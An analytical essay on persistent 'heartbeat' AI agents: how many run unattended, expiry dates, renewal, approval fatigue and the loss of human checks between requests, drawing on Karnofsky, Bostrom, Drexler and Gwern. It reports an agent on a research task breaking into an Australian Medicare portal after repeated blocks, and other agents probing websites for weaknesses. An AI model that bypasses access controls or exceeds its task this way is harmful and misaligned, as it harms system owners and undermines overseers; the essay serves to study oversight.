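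So the true figure for Moltbook could be two agents per owner or twenty, but the case shows that counts of owners and accounts can differ by a factor of almost a hundred. Companies that host agents or supply their models could produce a much better number. For example, they could publish how many agents had completed a run in the past week, how many customers these belonged to, and how many of the agents had received no message from a person in that week. The last figure would also help show what happens when people lose interest.

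### Agents that nobody puts away

Leaving a hammer on the bench prevents harm as well as throwing it away does. An agent can keep acting after its user loses interest, so someone has to switch it off. In the interview from Zittrain and colleagues, Zittrain calls this the "set-it-and-forget-it" quality of agents and worries that "whoever got it started might be long gone".

His most unpleasant example is a modern curse. Somebody with a grudge pays $500 for an agent to harass another person online wherever their name appears, using enough accounts to resemble an angry crowd, and the agent continues after the grudge fades. At the average price in Google's demonstration, about 35 cents per million tokens, $500 would pay for roughly 283,000 runs of 5,000 tokens each, or one every half hour for 16 years. A real curse would cost more, since writing abuse takes more tokens than checking a mailbox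 and the agent would need somewhere to run. Social networks would probably also close many of the accounts, but the $500 could easily keep the agent running after the grudge had faded.

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, relates the number of agents running to how long each one lasts:

number running = rate of starts × average lifetime

If 20 people an hour enter a café and stay for half an hour on average, there will be 10 people in it on average. Similarly, if people start 1,000 agents a day and each runs for 90 days, there are 90,000 running, because all those started in the past 90 days are still running.

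Now suppose that everyone loses interest in agents and nobody starts another. The existing agents don't need anyone to use them, so 60,000 are still running after a month and 30,000 after two months, and the last one stops on day 90. Over those three months they do about four million agent-days of work, or nearly 200 million heartbeats at 48 a day, though their owners may have stopped paying attention.

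In practice, lifetimes will vary, so some agents will last well beyond the average. If the average is still 90 days but each agent has the same small chance of ending on any given day, about 33,000 will be left after 90 days and about 1,600 after a year.

Agents that start other agents make the decline even slower. Zittrain compares abandoned agents to space junk, which produces more junk when pieces collide. When agents can start others, the rate of starts in Little's formula includes their starts as well as people's. If each agent starts an average of half an agent in its lifetime, and all last 90 days, the number running doubles to 180,000. When people stop starting agents, the rate of starts falls but does not drop to zero, because agents are still starting others. Two neglected agents that answer each other's emails would keep adding runs without adding agents.

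### Why most neglected agents stop

One reply is that agents depend on people in ways that space junk doesn't. *Much Ado About Autonomy*, a newsletter essay, argues that agents inherit their credentials, identity and permission from the people who deploy them, and that the vast majority come from someone who holds an account with a model provider. The essay offers no data, but this matches how the products work.

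A neglected agent can fail in many ways. Its owner's bank card may expire, a password may change, the mail service may require a new login, or the maker may retire the model. Suppose an agent needs a machine, a model account and a mail login, and each has an even chance of lasting a year without attention. If these chances are independent, only one neglected agent in eight will still be fully working after a year. With six such needs, the figure would be one in 64.

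People also remember that they have an agent when they are billed for it. At Google's average price, a household agent that used 100,000 tokens at each of its 48 daily wake-ups would cost about $620 a year, which most families would notice. The stop part of the condition therefore still holds in a weaker but useful form: an agent usually stops some time after people stop using it.

The delay could be long, though, if the agent is cheap to run. At 5,000 tokens per wake-up, the yearly cost falls to about $31. Prices vary between models, but a charge that small can go unnoticed on a card statement for years, as old gym and magazine subscriptions do for many people.

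Each of the dependencies can also disappear. Prepaid computing removes the monthly bill. Zittrain imagines somebody endowing a program on a blockchain, a ledger spread over many computers, so that it keeps running, much as an endowment pays for the upkeep of a cemetery plot. Shutting down the whole blockchain to stop one program would be excessive and perhaps impossible.

Company accounts create a more ordinary problem. An employee sets up an agent that emails a weekly report to suppliers, using a login that belongs to the team, and then leaves. The company cancels the employee's own login but not the team's, so the agent keeps running, and its cost is hard to notice in a large monthly invoice. To the suppliers, the agent looks like a functioning part of the company.

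An agent that runs on its owner's machine needs no hosting company. According to Willison (2026), OpenClaw and its imitators generally run on personal hardware. Most of these agents probably still need a paid model, so their owners keep paying for one. If the model also runs on the machine, the owner pays only for electricity. An agent on a laptop will soon stop if its owner closes the lid every evening, but an agent on a small home server may keep running.

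Partial failures can be worse than complete ones. If the login that the agent uses to message its owner stops working first, the agent can keep emailing other people while its owner no longer receives its reports. An agent that has stopped may also start again. When an OpenClaw owner turns on an old computer, the program could run recurring jobs that it missed.

These exceptions may be rare, but by Little's law even a small share of long-lived agents can make up most of those running. Suppose that of 1,000 agents started each day, 950 last 30 days and the other 50, on accounts that nobody reviews, last 1,230 days, or a little over three years. The average lifetime is again 90 days, so 90,000 agents are eventually running at once. Of these, 28,500 are short-lived (950 × 30) and 61,500 are long-lived (50 × 1,230).

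So 95% of agents end within a month, as the reply predicts, but two-thirds of the agents running on any day are ones nobody looks after. If people stopped starting agents, the short-lived ones would be gone in a month, but about 43,000 of the unattended ones would still be running a year later. The lifetimes here are invented, and the numbers take more than three years to build up, which is longer than agents of this kind have been common. One year after the first start, only about 18,000 unattended agents would be running, so an early count would make the problem look small.

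### What an expiry date would restore

One remedy is to limit how long an agent can run without a person renewing it. By Little's law, this limits the number of neglected agents, whatever their owners do. The table shows the effect for the 50 neglected agents started each day in the example.

| Agent expires unless renewed after | Most neglected agents running at once | Renewals a year for an agent in use |
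|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 350 | 52 |
| 30 days | 1,500 | 12 |
| 90 days | 4,500 | 4 |
| 1 year | 18,250 | 1 |
| Never | 61,500 | 0 |

A 30-day limit would cut the neglected group by more than 97%. It would also mostly restore the stop part of the condition, because effects would end within a month of people losing interest. Some products already have such limits. Recurring loops in Claude Code, for example, expire after seven days. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions. An expiry date does something similar when the owner disappears.

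Zittrain's proposed limit for agents, modelled on the one for internet packets, counts steps instead of days. This works well for fast programs that have gone wrong, such as two agents locked in conversation, but poorly for slow ones. If a step is one tool call and each run takes three, an agent that wakes every half hour would reach a 10,000-step limit in about ten weeks, while one that wakes once a week would take 64 years. Limiting both steps and days, and stopping the agent when it reaches either limit, would cover both fast and slow programs.

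The internet's rule works because routers enforce it, so it applies to every packet. An agent's expiry date should likewise be set on something another party controls, such as its mail login or its key to the model provider, because a date in a file the agent can edit would be much weaker. An agent with a local model would keep running on its owner's machine, but once its outside logins expired, it could do much less to anyone else. An agent that starts others should give them only its own remaining time, because a chain of agents that each started with a fresh 30 days could run indefinitely.

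Renewal also has to involve a person. The household agent is instructed to confirm things already in the calendar, so if "renew the agent" were there, it might well answer the renewal email itself. The request should go somewhere the agent has no access, such as the owner's phone. People may still approve it without thinking. Zittrain notes that users readily grant permissions to an app that shows them a dancing hamster. A careless click still has some value because it shows that the owner is alive and reachable, but it doesn't show whether the agent is doing its job well.

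Expiry dates can also switch off agents that people still need. Somebody who spends six weeks in hospital may need the agent that pays the rent more than ever, but a 30-day limit would stop it. Owners could choose longer periods for such tasks, or name a second person who can renew the agent. Agents that can spend money or write to strangers should probably have a short expiry date, though one that only reads the weather forecast hardly needs any.

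For agents that slip through, Zittrain suggests labels that work like licence plates. A label would mark a message as coming from an agent and give a way to reach the person or program behind it, without publicly revealing a name. It could also show how many steps the agent is allowed, so that a very large number would raise suspicion. He proposes to encourage labels by capping the liability of those who use them. He also expects that businesses would be wary of unlabelled agents, so a pizza shop, for example, could refuse an unlabelled order for a thousand pizzas.

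A supplier who gets a strange report from the departed employee's agent could then use the label to alert the company, which might not know that the agent exists. Zittrain points out that nobody currently keeps an inventory of where these systems are running or who set them up. Space junk has at least a partial inventory, because the US military tracks the larger pieces, although tracking doesn't remove them.

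## The argument that every request is a chance to check

An owner who has to renew an agent every 30 days looks at it about twelve times a year. Someone who uses a chatbot looks at it every time, because they typed the request and are waiting for the answer. This is a large part of why chatbots seem safe, and the reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. Each task begins with a request from a person.
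2. Before the work starts, somebody can judge the request. The user may think better of it, or the maker's software may refuse it.
3. When the work ends, somebody sees the result before asking for anything else.
4. So a mistake affects one task at most before somebody has a chance to stop it.

The argument relies on the trigger and presence parts of the act-only-when-used condition. It assumes only that the system waits for a request, not that it is honest or well designed. If a chatbot addresses a letter to the wrong teacher, the parent has one bad letter, still on the screen where they can check it.

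### Tools, genies and services

Long before anyone sold persistent agents, people who worried about very powerful AI proposed systems that act only when asked. They relied on the pause between requests less than the argument suggests.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised a charity that hoped to give a vastly intelligent AI goals that suit humans. He thought it safer to build a "tool". In his account, tools and agents both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for a person, along with other actions that score well. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores several routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it.

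The driver's decision provides the pause, but Karnofsky attributed much of the safety to other features of the program. He argued that a program like this has no overarching want, so it has no reason to trick anyone, and that it shows its reasoning openly. He was even willing to give up some of the pauses. If a tool needed more data, programmers could let it skip particular steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

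*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), from the charity's side, reclassified such tools as "planning Oracles". The philosopher Nick Bostrom also used the word "oracle" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which sorts powerful AIs partly by when they stop. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate and needs no further commands. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, points out that a sovereign can be quite modest in scope, such as an AI that works in an office and never takes over the world. By that definition, the household agent instructed to confirm what is in the calendar is a sovereign, though its scope is very small.

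Bostrom thought the genie's pause between commands was worth little. People can tell a genie to stop or to undo its work, but that helps only if it still obeys, and a genie that had come to treat one command as its final goal would ignore the next. Designers could make a genie describe its plans and ask for confirmation, but they could do the same with a sovereign. An oracle has an advantage because people can seal it off from the world and can check some of its answers, such as mathematical proofs, much more easily than they could find them.

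Bostrom was writing about machines far more capable than people, but many failures of present agents are more mundane. When one of the agents in the Northeastern study kept answering the same emails, the researchers reworded its instruction. A stop command works on a failure like that as soon as somebody gives it, so the pause is more useful for these agents than Bostrom thought it would be for a superintelligent genie.

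Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an encyclopedia entry on systems like Bostrom's genie, makes the case for the pause more directly. Such a system can question its user before and during a task, as long as it recognises that something is ambiguous. That condition is hard to meet, because an agent that has misread an instruction usually doesn't doubt its reading.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, relied on limits instead. He expected AI to consist mostly of services, which he said do what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources" (*Reframing superintelligence*, EA Global, 2018). A translation service, for example, stops when the translation is finished. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* contrasts this with an agent that pursues open-ended goals for an unlimited time. Drexler also distinguished taking part in AI research from guiding and monitoring it, which he thought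 people could do from outside the main loop of the work. His argument therefore didn't depend on a person stopping the machine at every step.

A persistent agent fits both descriptions contrasted on LessWrong. Each run has a limited job and usually a time limit, so it looks much like one of Drexler's services, but the series of runs may never end.

The reading group's notes also distinguish a tool's lack of goals from its direction by a person, which Karnofsky's tool combined. They describe an "autonomous tool" that reads scientific papers all day and writes popular books without any further goal. An agent on a timer could be like that. It would no longer pause for a person to check it, but it would keep Karnofsky's other main source of safety, because an agent without goals still has no reason to deceive its owner.

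### Why people remove the pause

Someone has to sit through all this waiting. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that people will therefore replace tools with agents. Gwern's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time, then even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by at most

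1/h

When human oversight takes half the time of a trading decision, a faster model can at most double the firm's speed. Suppose the household agent drafts its email to the swimming club in 40 seconds and the parent approves it six hours later. The wait for approval is then 99.8% of the total time, and a model ten times as fast would save 36 seconds.

But the pressure to remove people varies a great deal between jobs, because a trading firm can't wait six hours as the swimming club can. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change in places, but expects the pressure to remain. Drexler doubted that competition gives people much reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. People have also used spreadsheets for decades without showing much demand for one that edits the accounts overnight.

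The essay's other argument is that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose what to look up and how long to think will often reach better answers than one that must work with whatever it receives. That seems right, but it is a stronger reason to give a system tools than to give it a timer that lets it act between requests. For example, a chatbot can search the web forty times to answer one question and then stop until the next request.

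Anthropic's November 2026 guide gives reasons for the return of always-on agents that only partly overlap with Gwern's. Customers had begun asking how to build such agents into their products, which is the demand Gwern predicted. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* also attributes the labs' interest in agents to business sense and user demand. Anthropic's guide adds lower costs. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, switching from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 cut the cost of each solved task by 78%, while the saving on ordinary work was 40%. Because agents have nothing to do on most heartbeats, few owners would pay for them until each one was cheap.

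Anthropic's remaining reason is that the latest models have better judgement, including about when to check in with the user. Gwern expected firms to accept an AI that was worse than a person in many respects because the person was slow or expensive. On Anthropic's account, owners can leave agents alone because the agents check in when they should. If so, some pauses for human review remain, but the agents start them, so this check on the agents' judgement depends on that same judgement.

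An agent can act between human requests even if its model has no drive of its own. One commenter under *AGI isn't just a technology* objected that language models lack such a drive because they "react to stimuli, then go silent again". That may still describe them well, but a heartbeat agent receives a stimulus every half hour because its owner has scheduled one.

### No request to screen, and nobody to see the result

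The household agent's 10:00 run began with the instruction to check the mail and the calendar. A filter that checked only this opening text would have classified it as harmless in all 48 runs that day. The filter needed to check the swimming club's email, which the model received only after the run had started.

The same happens when a run starts from a saved note or a message from another agent. The agents on OpenAI's improvised message board were taking assignments that no user had typed, so there was no user request to screen. A check at the start of a run can't cover what the agent reads later. To replace request screening, checks have to cover both the incoming material and what the agent is about to do with it.

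Someone still checks the result of most agents' work, but late. Suppose the parent adds a line to the standing instruction: "Pay school bills under €20 when they arrive." At 23:00 the agent finds a €15 bill for a museum trip and pays it, but a fault prevents it from saving a note that the bill is paid. At 23:30 it finds the bill and pays it again, and it does the same every half hour. By the time the parent wakes up at 07:00, the agent has paid the bill 16 times, €240 in total. If the parent had asked for the payment and waited for the receipt, the only error would have been the missing note, and the school would have received €15.

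An error that recurs at every heartbeat can happen D/i times before anyone sees it, where D is the time between human checks and i is the time between heartbeats. With a heartbeat every 30 minutes, the error can happen 120 times over a 60-hour weekend and 672 times over a two-week holiday.

The delay also gives errors more chances to begin. Suppose a lasting fault has a small chance p of starting at any wake-up and then affects every run until somebody looks. Over n wake-ups, the expected number of bad runs is about

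p × (n + (n − 1) + … + 1) = p × n(n + 1)/2

A fault that starts at the first wake-up affects all n runs before the next check, one that starts at the second affects n − 1, and so on. If p, the chance of a fault starting at any given wake-up, is 1 in 1,000, the expected number of bad runs in a night of 16 wake-ups is 0.136, compared with 0.016 if somebody checked after each run. Doubling the delay to 32 wake-ups between checks nearly quadruples the expected number, to about 0.53.

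Many mistakes happen only once, such as a misread date, and checking late only delays their correction. Other people may also notice a mistake before the owner does. The bank might block the third identical payment, or the school might call to ask why it was overpaid.

### Twelve weeks to report a break-in

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website with figures on health spending. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI's research team had told the agent to research public spending on medicines, as part of an internal test of what its models could do. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, says the subject was medical spending. In Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare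 Portal*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the models were looking for answers and statistics about Australia and then took actions the company did not intend. In all three accounts the agent was doing research, and none mentions anyone asking it to break in.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on screening requests. A person did start the work by asking what Australia spends on medicines, and a careful reviewer would have approved that question.

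The agent was an internal model without the safeguards that public models usually have. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The Medicare site also blocked its requests repeatedly, but the agent got in between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time. It read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI and the Australian government report no evidence that it reached personal records.

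OpenAI learned of this in August, and its security team had documented the episode by the 12th. The team had reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", partly because of the Hugging Face breach. A person spending ten seconds on each run would need more than 300 years without sleep to check a billion of them. At that scale, nobody will see the result of each run before the next one starts.

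On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on the 15th, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

About twelve weeks passed between the break-in and the email. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover the break-in and about four more to report it. Those last four weeks were ordinary corporate delay, unrelated to how agents work. The agency apparently hadn't noticed the intrusion either, so both organizations lacked the person who would normally see the result.

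The case is evidence about late discovery more than about timers, because staff had given the agent the task it was doing. It is also unclear how often such incidents happen. Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026) reports that Transluce, a research organisation, found three further episodes from May and June in which agents looked for weaknesses in websites after ordinary searches had failed. Transluce saw no sign that any of these attempts succeeded, and it could directly link only two to agents attributed to OpenAI.

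### Approval, logs and summaries

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The company that deployed the agent could have prevented this by requiring explicit approval before the agent acted. The airline could also have prevented it by requiring a person's consent to each purchase.

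Requiring the owner's approval restores the first pause in a better place. Nobody would have objected to the request for cheesecake supplies, but most people would notice a flight to Tokyo if they had to approve it. Approval also works while the owner is asleep, as long as the agent treats silence as a no. The payment for the museum trip would have waited until morning, with little harm. The courier's 17:40 update couldn't have waited, so it makes sense to let an agent message its own owner without approval.

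An agent that asks for approval too often can make the checks on its important actions worse. Suppose an owner is willing to spend ten minutes a day on approvals. If the agent asks five times, each request can have two minutes. If it asks 200 times, each gets three seconds, whether it is for a flight to Tokyo or for flour.

Asking for approval only rarely doesn't fully solve this, because bad requests are rare too. If one request in 1,000 should be refused, an owner who sees five a day will see the first bad one after 200 days on average. By then they will have correctly approved about a thousand requests in a row.

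Gwern gives examples of people who stop checking. Drivers follow their satnav without thinking, and the pressure of work was reportedly turning overseers of US drones into rubber stamps. In chess matches where people played with computer help, the human contribution was valuable at first, but from about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move. These cases make approval fatigue plausible among people overseeing agents, though none measures it. The Claude Code figures on automatic approval fit the same pattern, although experienced users also interrupted more often.

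In Karnofsky's account, programmers would stop checking a particular step only after it had become clear that the step worked. But an owner who turns off approvals in the third week because they are annoying has a few hundred harmless actions as evidence, and may never have seen the rare kind of action the check was for.

How much an approval request can achieve also depends on what it contains. The reading group's notes on genies point out that a machine that misjudges what you value will leave things you would object to out of its summary, because it fails to predict the objection. If the household agent had asked, "Delete 4,000 duplicates?" before it deleted the wrongly labelled family photos, a careful parent might well have agreed, because the question itself repeated the labelling error. Ordinary software could instead show the parent twenty of the photos and state whether the deletion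 can be reversed, without relying on the model's description.

Nobody has to read logs, so they don't cause fatigue, but problems recorded in them can also go unnoticed. A heartbeat agent produces thousands of entries a year, and most of them record an empty mailbox. But when someone has a reason to look, a log lets them find out what happened. OpenAI could find the Medicare break-in two months later only because it still had records of its runs.

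A daily summary is a compromise between the two. It brings back the second pause, up to 24 hours late, so a heartbeat agent can make the same error at most 48 times before the owner can read about it. The notes on Bostrom suggest that a daily check-in probably wouldn't be much of a burden, even with an AI that did an enormous number of tasks in between. Whether a day is soon enough depends on what the owner can still undo. The next morning, the owner can recover deleted photos from a bin that keeps them for 30 days, but can't take back a sent email. It therefore makes sense to require approval for irreversible actions and to put the rest in the summary.

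Some checks don't need a person. A rule in the payment software against paying the same bill twice would have stopped the museum payments at €15, at 23:30, while everyone was asleep. Such rules catch only the mistakes someone has anticipated, but repeated actions are easy to anticipate, and a heartbeat makes that kind of mistake worse.

### Requests that nobody checked

People send chatbots half-formed requests and paste the answers into emails unread, so it would be wrong to compare persistent agents with an ideal user who weighs every request and reads every answer. Gwern also expected that the more people trust a tool, the less they check before doing what it recommends. If people mostly did not check when making requests, an agent that acts between requests removes less oversight than the argument implies.

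A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a chatbot user properly checks one result in ten, chosen at random. That user will take ten tasks on average to notice a repeated error. The owner of the bill-paying agent slept through 16 repeats and saw the problem at breakfast. By number of mistakes, the careless chatbot user is not much better off than a careful owner of a heartbeat agent.

Having to make each request slows a system down even when the user pays no attention to the results. At three requests a day, the careless user takes more than three days to accumulate ten bad results, and in that time a colleague or the bank may notice something. The heartbeat agent accumulates ten in five hours, because a timer has replaced the user's requests. People who did read their results lose much more protection, since they used to stop an error after one task.

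A pause for approval also doesn't help if the owner turns it off. The owner of the agent MJ Rathbun told it to respond without asking, and might well have turned off an approval step too.
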